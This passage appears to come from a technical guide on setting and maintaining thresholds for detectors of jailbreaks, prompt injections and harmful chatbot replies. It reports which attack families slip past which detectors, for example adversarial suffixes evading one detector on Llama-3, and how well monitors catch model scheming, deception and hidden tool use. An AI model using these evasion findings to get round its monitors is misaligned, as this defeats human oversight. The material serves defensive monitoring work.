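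### Detection by attack family

A detector with the right FPR and a reasonable average TPR can still miss nearly every attack of one kind. Tehabsim and colleagues used real users' prompts from ToxicChat to set the threshold of MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal states with stored examples. Its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the 5% target. The table lists its TPR for five of the twelve attack families, with AUROC in brackets.

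| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adversarial suffix) | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| Zulu (translated request) | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| AutoDAN (evolved template) | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| DrAttack (request in parts) | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
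| PAIR (refined by another model) | 76.8% (0.936) | 82.8% (0.956) | 90.6% (0.977) | 72.6% (0.939) |
| Mean of all twelve | 57.0% (0.935) | 74.2% (0.962) | 60.8% (0.943) | 55.4% (0.912) |

The mean is a poor guide to protection because attackers can choose their method. On Llama-3, MTK has the best mean of the four models, but an attacker using the SAA prompts would almost always get past it.

On Llama-2, a slightly lower threshold would have caught every SAA prompt with only 11 more false alarms among the 500 benign test prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues note that this result is sensitive to chance variation in the threshold, so two equally careful calibrations could catch very different shares of these prompts. The miss on Llama-3 was not sensitive to this variation.

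All the original SAA prompts contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more from different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it. The detector could recognise the harmful requests, but the suffix lowered their scores below the threshold.

Detection was much worse at a 1% target. No detector that used the model's internal signals had a mean TPR above 41.6% on any of the four models. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. On Llama-2, all four internal detectors missed every SAA prompt. Windowed perplexity, which depends only on the wording, caught them all, although its mean AUROC over the twelve families was 0.574. It did less well on fluent attacks, so Tehabsim and colleagues suggest using it to supplement the other detectors.

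### Changing the detector's reference examples

An operator who finds such a gap will want to give the detector examples of the missed attack. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like the SAA attacks. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time, they reset the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate.

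| Model | SAA, original references | SAA, ordinary replacements | SAA, matching replacements | Other eleven families, original | Other eleven families, matching replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

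(The TPRs are averages over three sets of references, so the first column differs from the previous table.)

On three models, the new examples closed most or all of the gap but lowered detection of the other families by five to seven points. On Mistral, they made SAA detection slightly worse and cut detection of the other families by four fifths. A check on benign data could not have revealed this, because the threshold was set to the same target FPR before and after the change. A detector therefore needs retesting on every attack family after any change to its examples, including the families it already caught.

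### Ranking failures and threshold failures

When a detector misses most attacks of some kind, the remedy depends on whether the problem is in the scores or the threshold. In a ranking failure, harmful items do not score above benign ones, so no threshold can separate them. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA, so it nearly always scored the attack lower than a benign prompt. In a threshold failure, harmful items mostly score higher than benign ones but still fall below the threshold.

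Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found both kinds among detectors of prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in text that a model will process. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign standalone prompts, then kept it while testing other inputs. Across three released detectors, miss rates ranged from 1% for one detector on jailbreaks to 97% for another on "hijack" injections. A hijack injection places instructions in an email or table to change the model's task. Biswas also tested a language model as a judge, scoring each input by the probability that the model would answer "yes".

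The table compares two of these detectors on hijack injections with MTK on SAA. The last column follows from whether the FPR is above, at or below its target.

| Detector | AUROC | Target FPR | Measured FPR | TPR | Effect of a re-set on matching benign items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.909 | 1% | 0.1% | 19.5% | Lowers the threshold, so TPR can rise |
| MTK on Llama-2 | 0.942 | 5% | 5.4% | 11.4% | Almost none |
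| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 1% | 39.7% | 30.7% | Raises the threshold, so TPR can only fall |

Biswas describes the judge's misses as purely a threshold failure. The low FPR supports this, since the judge flagged only about one of the 778 benign documents and a corrected threshold would allow eight. But Biswas does not report the TPR at a corrected threshold. MTK had an even higher AUROC, yet it caught few SAA attacks with a correctly set threshold, so resetting the judge's threshold might help less than its AUROC suggests. Catching more of these attacks with MTK would require accepting more false alarms or changing the scores.

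ProtectAI-v2 flagged a larger share of harmless documents than of attacks. Raising its threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless documents would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the detector would also catch fewer than the 30.7% of attacks it caught before. The change would look like a successful repair to anyone monitoring only harmless documents.

Biswas emphasises that the three released detectors rated the attacks they missed as safe with an average confidence of at least 99%. Much of this follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, because any attack that scored below 0.028 was by definition rated at least 97.2% safe. A test of the injections on two live models is more informative. About 40% of the injections worked, and those that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught, so the misses were not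 mainly weak attacks.

### When attacks change over time

Detection can decline when attackers adopt new methods, even if the detector, the model and the benign traffic don't change. In that case the false-positive rate stays the same, and so does a threshold recalculated from benign items.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones from ten months of 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month's data to classify prompts as jailbreaks or benign. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

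The dates are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and Piet and colleagues sampled ten a day according to the votes. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, so real attacks on a defended service could change faster.

Retraining can recover the lost detection, sometimes without new human labels. In self-training, the current detector labels each week's prompts, and the developers train the next version on those labels. Starting from a month of human-labelled data, self-training raised the TPR at a 0.1% FPR from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same TPR as retraining with human labels every week. The table shows how the result at a 0.3% FPR depends on the starting data and the schedule.

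| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | TPR, never retrained | TPR, human labels | TPR, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |

Self-training works while each week's attacks resemble the previous week's closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. If the detector starts out inaccurate or goes too long between updates, it trains on its own labeling errors. Self-training also failed when Piet and colleagues kept the language model fixed and retrained only a classifier on top of it, a design similar to an activation probe. At a 1% FPR, the classifier's TPR was 96.4% without retraining, 95.6% after retraining on its own labels, and 99.9% after retraining on human labels.

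Entirely new kinds of attack are harder to detect. On two families of automatically generated jailbreaks absent from its training data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful replies. Piet and colleagues also built a slower monitor that starts from the model's replies. When a reply is harmful, the monitor separates the jailbreak wording from the request, tries the wording with ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the new replies cover at least five categories of harm. It caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts. At a 1% FPR, it did worse than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues propose using it to find new attacks for people to examine.

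More recent work also suggests that unfamiliar kinds of attack reduce detection more than gradual drift does. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to train classifiers of malicious prompts, holding out each dataset in turn for testing. Testing on held-out items from the training datasets, as is usual, overstated AUROC by 8.4 percentage points. Two released guard models, and language models used as judges, detected only 7% to 37% of indirect attacks on AI agents. These results are for different kinds of attack, not different dates, so they do not show how quickly a deployed detector would decline.

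### Adding detectors of unfamiliar items

If nobody can list future attacks, a detector could instead flag anything unlike its training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on whole conversations, including the model's replies, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training set of their benchmark, MOOD, and used them only for testing.

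They combined a guard model with two measures of unfamiliarity. One is perplexity, averaged over the words of the conversation. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal state h lies from those of safe training conversations:

distance = √((h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)).

Here m is the mean of the safe states and S is their covariance matrix, so a deviation from m counts more in directions where safe conversations vary little. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the unfamiliarity score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar harmful conversations. The table gives the TPR for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, with each threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

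| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |
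| Mean including familiar harmful conversations | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The guard model's 90.8% is weak evidence of how it will handle failures it has not seen. Measuring unfamiliarity helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with insecure code or deception about tools. In tool deception, only a few words in a long conversation are unusual, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides them.

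This approach can cause many false alarms when harmless users do something new. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 98.4%, even though the FPR on familiar conversations was still 1%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance's training data cut the rate to 7.6%, with no loss of detection on average. An operator would therefore need to review unfamiliar benign traffic quickly and add it to the reference data, taking the same precautions to keep out harmful items as with any other benign reference.

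### Building and reading a canary set

An operator can measure detection directly with a canary set if its labelled harmful items stay out of the detector's training data and reference examples.

The operator collects test items for each category of harm in the service's policy, including several kinds of attack per category. Using only blatant examples could hide a loss of detection, because they would stay above the threshold even after a large drop in scores. People should check the labels. If the detector scores replies, the test items need to be complete replies or conversations, and some should come from the updated model, because it may word harmful answers differently from the old one.

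If a category has 80 items and the true TPR is 70%, the standard error of the measured TPR is

√(0.7 × 0.3/80) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percentage points. The measured value will usually fall between 60% and 80%, so the set can reveal a collapse but not a small decline. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 525 items per category.

Comparing the same items before and after an update is more precise than comparing two separate samples. Suppose 10 of the 80 items drop below the threshold after an update and 2 rise above it, so the TPR falls by 10 points. If the update had no overall effect on detection, each of the 12 changed items would be equally likely to move in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. With two independent samples of 80, a 10-point difference could easily arise by chance.

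The operator should compare each category separately. If the TPR falls from 70% to 50% in one of three equally sized categories and stays at 70% in the other two, the overall TPR falls only to 63%.

Shire and Kim used a canary set with 47 to 99 harmful prompts in each of three categories. After an update, they measured how far TPR fell in each category at the frozen threshold, and raised an alarm if the largest fall was big enough. They tested this check on updates designed to weaken detection in a single category. In three cases, the probe lost at least 10 points of TPR in that category, both at the frozen threshold and after the threshold was re-set on benign prompts. The canary check raised an alarm in all three cases, while the AUROC rule and the estimated-rate check raised none. The AUROC rule pools all categories and the estimated-rate check uses only benign scores, so neither is well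 suited to finding a loss in one category.

This result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance would give, because Shire and Kim designed the canary check after seeing the results of the updates. The check raised no false alarms in 603 comparisons with harmless updates, but they had chosen its alarm level to ensure that. The canary set also gave only rough estimates of the size of a loss. Five of nine were within a factor of 1.5 of the loss on the main test prompts.

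A canary set measures detection only for the categories and attacks it contains. If neither the detector nor the model has changed, the same items get the same scores, so the measured true-positive rate stays constant even while new attacks get through. The operator has to keep adding recent attacks, and should record when each one was added to compare detection of old and new attacks.

The set must also stay secret. Someone who knows its items could preserve detection of those items while weakening it for others, and the check would show no change. Public benchmark prompts, which Shire and Kim used in their experiment, are therefore a poor choice for a deployed service.

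## Running a threshold in service

An operator can measure both error rates with a benign reference set and a canary set, but someone still has to decide when to measure them and how to act on the results. Those decisions are easier if the operator records the detector, model and traffic each threshold was chosen for, because a value such as 2.31 means little without them.

### What to record

The table shows an invented record for an activation probe that scores a chatbot's replies.

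| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Detector | Probe version 7 |
| Monitored model | Chat model 4.1 |
| Input template | Chat template 3, system prompt 12 |
| Policy | March edition |
| Benign reference | 10,000 replies from 1–14 March, top 500 checked by hand |
| Target and unit of alarm | 1% of replies |
| Threshold | 2.31, the 100th-highest reference score |
| Measured FPR | 1.04% of 10,000 other benign replies (95% interval 0.84% to 1.24%) |
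| Canary TPR | 70% of 400 items; by category 61%, 68%, 73% and 78% |
| Date and owner | 16 March, head of user safety |

The target FPR and the measured FPR need separate entries. A threshold set at the 100th-highest score among 10,000 benign replies flags 1% of them by construction, so the FPR has to be measured on other benign replies.

The record should also include how staff checked the benign labels. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates its detectors and warns that a labelling error rate above the target false positive rate would be unworkable.

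Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) propose similar records in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a workshop paper whose guidelines are not a formal standard. They recommend a complete, time-stamped log of model updates, fine-tuning and changes to safety layers, stored so that tampering is detectable. They also recommend collecting as little personal data as possible, which is hard to reconcile with keeping thousands of real conversations to rescore later. They acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it. One compromise is to remove personal information from real traffic, as Kramár and colleagues did. Replacing real prompts with curated ones is riskier, because thresholds set on curated prompts carried over poorly to real users in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests.

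### When to measure again

An operator should measure both error rates after any change to the detector, the monitored model, the input template or the policy, and when a new group of users arrives. The items to score depend on what changed.

| Change | Benign items to score | Canary items to score |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained detector | Stored replies | Stored replies |
| Updated model, template or system prompt | New replies to the stored prompts | Stored replies, plus harmful replies from the updated model |
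| New policy | Stored replies, relabelled | Stored replies, relabelled |
| New group of users | Recent replies to those users | Stored replies, if the threshold moves |

After a model update, staff should collect new replies from the updated model, because running the old model's replies through it would miss any change in how it words its answers. They should also read the highest-scoring new replies before counting them as benign, since the updated model may have given a harmful answer to an innocent prompt.

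When a new policy prohibits a topic, some items in the benign reference change label and belong in the canary set. An operator who doesn't move them will count correct alarms as false ones.

Retraining produces a new detector even when the training data stay the same. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and found that results could vary substantially from run to run.

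Customers may not know when a supplier changes their detector. Cisco describes customers who unknowingly start using a newer version and find that it blocks requests the old one allowed a few hours earlier. A customer can detect a change by scoring the same few hundred items every day. An unchanged detector should give almost exactly the same scores each time, so a clear difference means the supplier has changed something.

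Regular checks are also necessary because traffic can change without any release. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, safety filter changes and significant traffic shifts. They don't base those intervals on traffic volume, even though volume makes a large difference. The table uses the sample sizes given earlier for a 90% chance of detecting a doubled FPR, which are 1,200 benign items at a 1% target and 12,000 at a 0.1% target.

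| Benign items per day | Time to collect sample, 1% target | Extra false alarms in 30 days, 1% target | Time to collect sample, 0.1% target | Extra false alarms in 30 days, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 minutes | 300,000 | 17 minutes | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 3,000 | 1.2 days | 300 |
| 300 | 4 days | 90 | 40 days | 9 |

The columns for extra false alarms show how many a doubled FPR would add if left uncorrected for a month. For the largest service, a monthly check is far too slow, and a daily one takes little work because staff need to read only the flagged items in the sample. For the smallest, a monthly check at a 0.1% target would not have enough data, but the delay would add only nine false alarms.

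The interval also depends on the smallest change worth detecting. At a 1% target, detecting a rise to 1.5%, rather than to 2%, takes about 4,100 items, or two weeks of traffic for the smallest service.

The canary set needs regular updates with recent attacks. Yearly updates would be too slow if attacks change as fast as those that Piet and colleagues studied.

### From measurement to decision

Before measuring anything, the operator should decide how much change to tolerate. Sidhu and colleagues recommend documented tolerance bands for false positives and false negatives, but don't suggest values.

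Suppose the example service, with a million items a day, has enough reviewers to handle 15,000 false alarms a day. This sets the upper limit for the FPR at 1.5%. The lower limit should depend on how much detection the operator is willing to lose. In the example with normal distributions, lowering the FPR to 0.67% would reduce the TPR from 75% to 70%, and the operator might accept no larger loss. The band then runs from 0.67% to 1.5%. For the canary set, the operator might tolerate a fall of 5 points overall and 10 in any category.

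The band also has to be wide compared with the measurement error. If a detector's true FPR is exactly 1%, its measured FPR on 1,000 benign items would fall outside this band about 18% of the time. With 10,000 items, that would almost never happen.

The operator can then follow four steps after a change:

1. Measure the FPR at the old threshold.
2. If it is outside the band, compute a new threshold by the recorded rule and check it on other benign items.
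3. Measure the canary TPR at whichever threshold now gives an acceptable FPR.
4. Choose an action from the table below.

| FPR at old threshold | Canary TPR at acceptable FPR | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Within tolerance | Within tolerance | Leave the threshold alone |
| Outside tolerance | Within tolerance | Re-set the threshold |
| Within or outside tolerance | Below tolerance | Repair the scores or retrain the detector |

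Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the example record replaces model 4.1 with model 4.2. The operator runs the 10,000 stored benign prompts through the new model, scores the replies, and finds that 310 exceed the old threshold. The FPR is 3.1%, with a 95% interval of 2.8% to 3.4%, so false alarms would rise from about 10,400 to 31,000 a day. The canary TPR at the old threshold has risen from 70% to 84%, but detection hasn't necessarily improved, because the detector now flags three times as many harmless replies.

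The operator sets the new threshold at the 100th-highest of the new benign scores. This threshold flags 112 of 10,000 other replies from the new model, or 1.12%, with an interval of 0.91% to 1.33%. The canary TPR is 71% overall and 60%, 69%, 75% and 80% in the four categories. Both error rates are within tolerance, so the operator adopts the new threshold.

The decision would be different if the TPRs for the four categories had been 62%, 35%, 74% and 77%. The overall TPR would be 62%, and detection in one category would have fallen by almost half. Lowering the threshold could recover some of the lost detections, but it would also raise more false alarms on everything else. It would be better to keep model 4.1 in service with its old threshold while developers repair the scores or retrain the probe. Retraining has a good chance of working, as it usually did in Duan's tests. The operator then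 starts again at step 1, because either fix changes the scores.

A smaller change might need no action. If an edit to the system prompt raised the FPR to 1.18% and left the canary TPR at 69%, the operator would record the measurements and keep the threshold. But the operator should compare each measurement with the original target, not the previous release. Five updates that each raise the FPR by a relative 10% take it from 1% to 1.61%, although none looks important by itself.

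Some results will not show whether the false-positive rate is above or below the limit. For example, if 145 of 10,000 benign replies exceed the threshold, the interval runs from about 1.2% to 1.7%, which includes the limit, so the operator should score more items before deciding.

New users can force a choice between a higher FPR and a lower TPR. In the earlier example, security students made up a fifth of benign traffic and raised the FPR from 1% to 2.6%. Bringing it back to 1% requires a threshold of about 2.77, which lowers the TPR from 75% to 59% and lets through 160 more harmful items a day, even though the detector, the model and the attacks have not changed. Under the procedure above, the operator should instead retrain the detector with the students' harmless questions among its benign examples.

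A separate threshold for the students would avoid that loss for everyone else. It would have to be 3.33 to flag 1% of the students' questions, and the TPR would then be only 37% for an attacker who obtained a student account. A separate threshold makes sense only if the operator can verify who is a student.

### Trying a change and undoing it

Before a new threshold takes effect, the operator can run it beside the old one for about a week. If only the threshold is changing, this adds almost no computation, since the detector scores each item once and the software compares that score with both thresholds. Testing a new model takes more computation, because it has to answer copies of users' prompts while the old model continues to serve the users. This is called shadow deployment. It imitates long conversations imperfectly, because each user is responding to what the old model said.

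Reviewers learn most from items that only one of the two thresholds flags. In the worked case, about 19,900 of the new model's replies each day would score between the thresholds. If the canary TPRs of 84% and 71% hold for live traffic, about 130 of these replies are harmful, or one in 150, so a random sample of 300 should contain about two harmful ones. If reviewers find twenty, the new threshold is letting through far more harm than expected from the canary set, and the operator should stop the change.

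Swanda and colleagues describe a release process built on this idea. Cisco never edits a detector in service. It deploys each new version alongside the current one and keeps the components of both fixed. Staff first run the new version on a curated set of prompts, and the threat-intelligence team and the model's owners review the differences. They correct systematic errors with simple text-matching rules, then run the new version in shadow mode in production. If it does well, Cisco gradually moves customers to it. The process takes several days to several weeks. Cisco decides whether to proceed based on changes in the TPR, the flag rate and the FPR at the operating point.

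Swanda and colleagues describe the process but publish no numerical limits for these changes and no error rates from before and after a release, so readers can't judge how well it works. The process is also weaker when customers don't share their prompts, because Cisco then looks for a higher flag rate on synthetic or previously captured prompts, which may score differently from those customers' real traffic.

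The text-matching rules are also useful in an emergency. A new rule affects the alarms more predictably than a retrained model does, so staff can release it quickly to stop a burst of false alarms or block a newly discovered attack while developers work on a lasting fix.

Keeping the old version makes a change easy to reverse, provided that the operator restores the model, detector and threshold together. Suppose an update raises every score in the normal example by 0.5, and the operator moves the threshold from 2.33 to 2.83. Engineers then find an unrelated fault in the new model and restore the old one, but forget the threshold. The FPR falls to 0.24% and the TPR to 57%, and the mistake could last for months because reviewers see only a drop in false alarms. Storing the model, detector and threshold as a single release prevents this mistake.

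Before the change takes effect, the operator should also choose the conditions for reverting it. In the example, these could be a sampled FPR below 0.67% or above 1.5%, or a drop of more than 10 points in any canary category.

### Who approves a change

Hospitals face a similar problem with software that looks for disease in medical images. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to manage such software after a hospital installs it. The right operating point depends on what the software is used for. Screening for breast cancer, for example, needs a different balance between missed cases and false alarms than the later assessment of a suspected case. The right point can also depend on the region and the doctors' preferences.

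Cardoso and colleagues therefore recommend testing several thresholds on each hospital's own patients before the software goes into use. Afterwards, staff track its error rates, and signs of drift trigger a review. Experts label a recent set of images without seeing the software's output, to measure reliably how much its performance has fallen. The hospital can then retrain the model, adjust its threshold or withdraw it. Withdrawal is also a reasonable option for a detector of harmful outputs if repeated repairs fail and another detector can take over.

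Software could also adjust the operating point continuously, but Cardoso and colleagues wrote in 2023 that regulations in some places made fully automatic recalibration infeasible. They recommend adjusting it periodically in consultation with medical leaders. The reason for consulting them applies equally to chatbots. Choosing an operating point means deciding how many harmless people to inconvenience for each harmful case caught, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

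The comparison with hospitals has limits. A hospital often learns later whether a patient had the disease, so it can measure missed cases. Few chatbot operators can do this, and they also face attackers who, unlike patients, try to avoid detection. These differences strengthen the case for human approval but also make slow approval more harmful. One compromise is to let staff on duty return to an earlier approved release immediately, but require the owner's approval for any new threshold.

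Sidhu and colleagues recommend that any rule for suppressing alerts be open to audit and never hide alerts in high-severity categories. Raising a threshold also suppresses alerts, so an increase should require checking the canary TPR for the most serious categories, even when the aim is only to restore the FPR.

### What developers disclose

In their research, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than fixing the FPR in advance. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. At that threshold, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in the test data, 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations on the subject. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of attacks that another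 model had rewritten as stories.

Repeating this rule after an update can change the FPR even if benign scores stay the same. In the normal example, weights of 50 and 5 give a threshold of 2.27, with an FPR of 1.2% and a TPR of 77%. If harmful scores then fall by 0.5, the best threshold drops to 2.17, the FPR rises to 1.5% and the TPR falls to 63%. A fixed 1% FPR target would keep false alarms steady but leave the TPR at 57%. The weighted rule's result depends on the weights and on which attacks the developers included, so an operator who uses it should record both along with the threshold.

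Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the main text of their paper gives neither the threshold used on live traffic nor a schedule for resetting it.

Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, measured their system's 0.05% flag rate on live traffic in a shadow deployment. In an earlier two-stage version, they set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat when that stage ran alone. They set the first stage's threshold using harmful data instead, so that it flagged the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. The first stage then passed about 10% of traffic to the second.

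A two-stage system needs a record for each threshold. If an update lowered the first stage's scores, attacks would pass without reaching the second stage, and the overall flag rate would hardly change because so few alarms are real. The share of traffic sent to the second stage would be a better warning sign. If it fell from 10% to 4%, the operator would know the first stage had become more permissive and could run the canary set through it.

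Developers' general safety policies contain less detail. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public frameworks of eleven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found explicit commitments to monitor outputs in six and vague or high-level ones in the other five. Their summaries of the frameworks mention classifiers, logs, bug bounties and incident teams, but no false-positive rates or rules for resetting detector thresholds. They caution that public documents do not reflect everything a company does internally.
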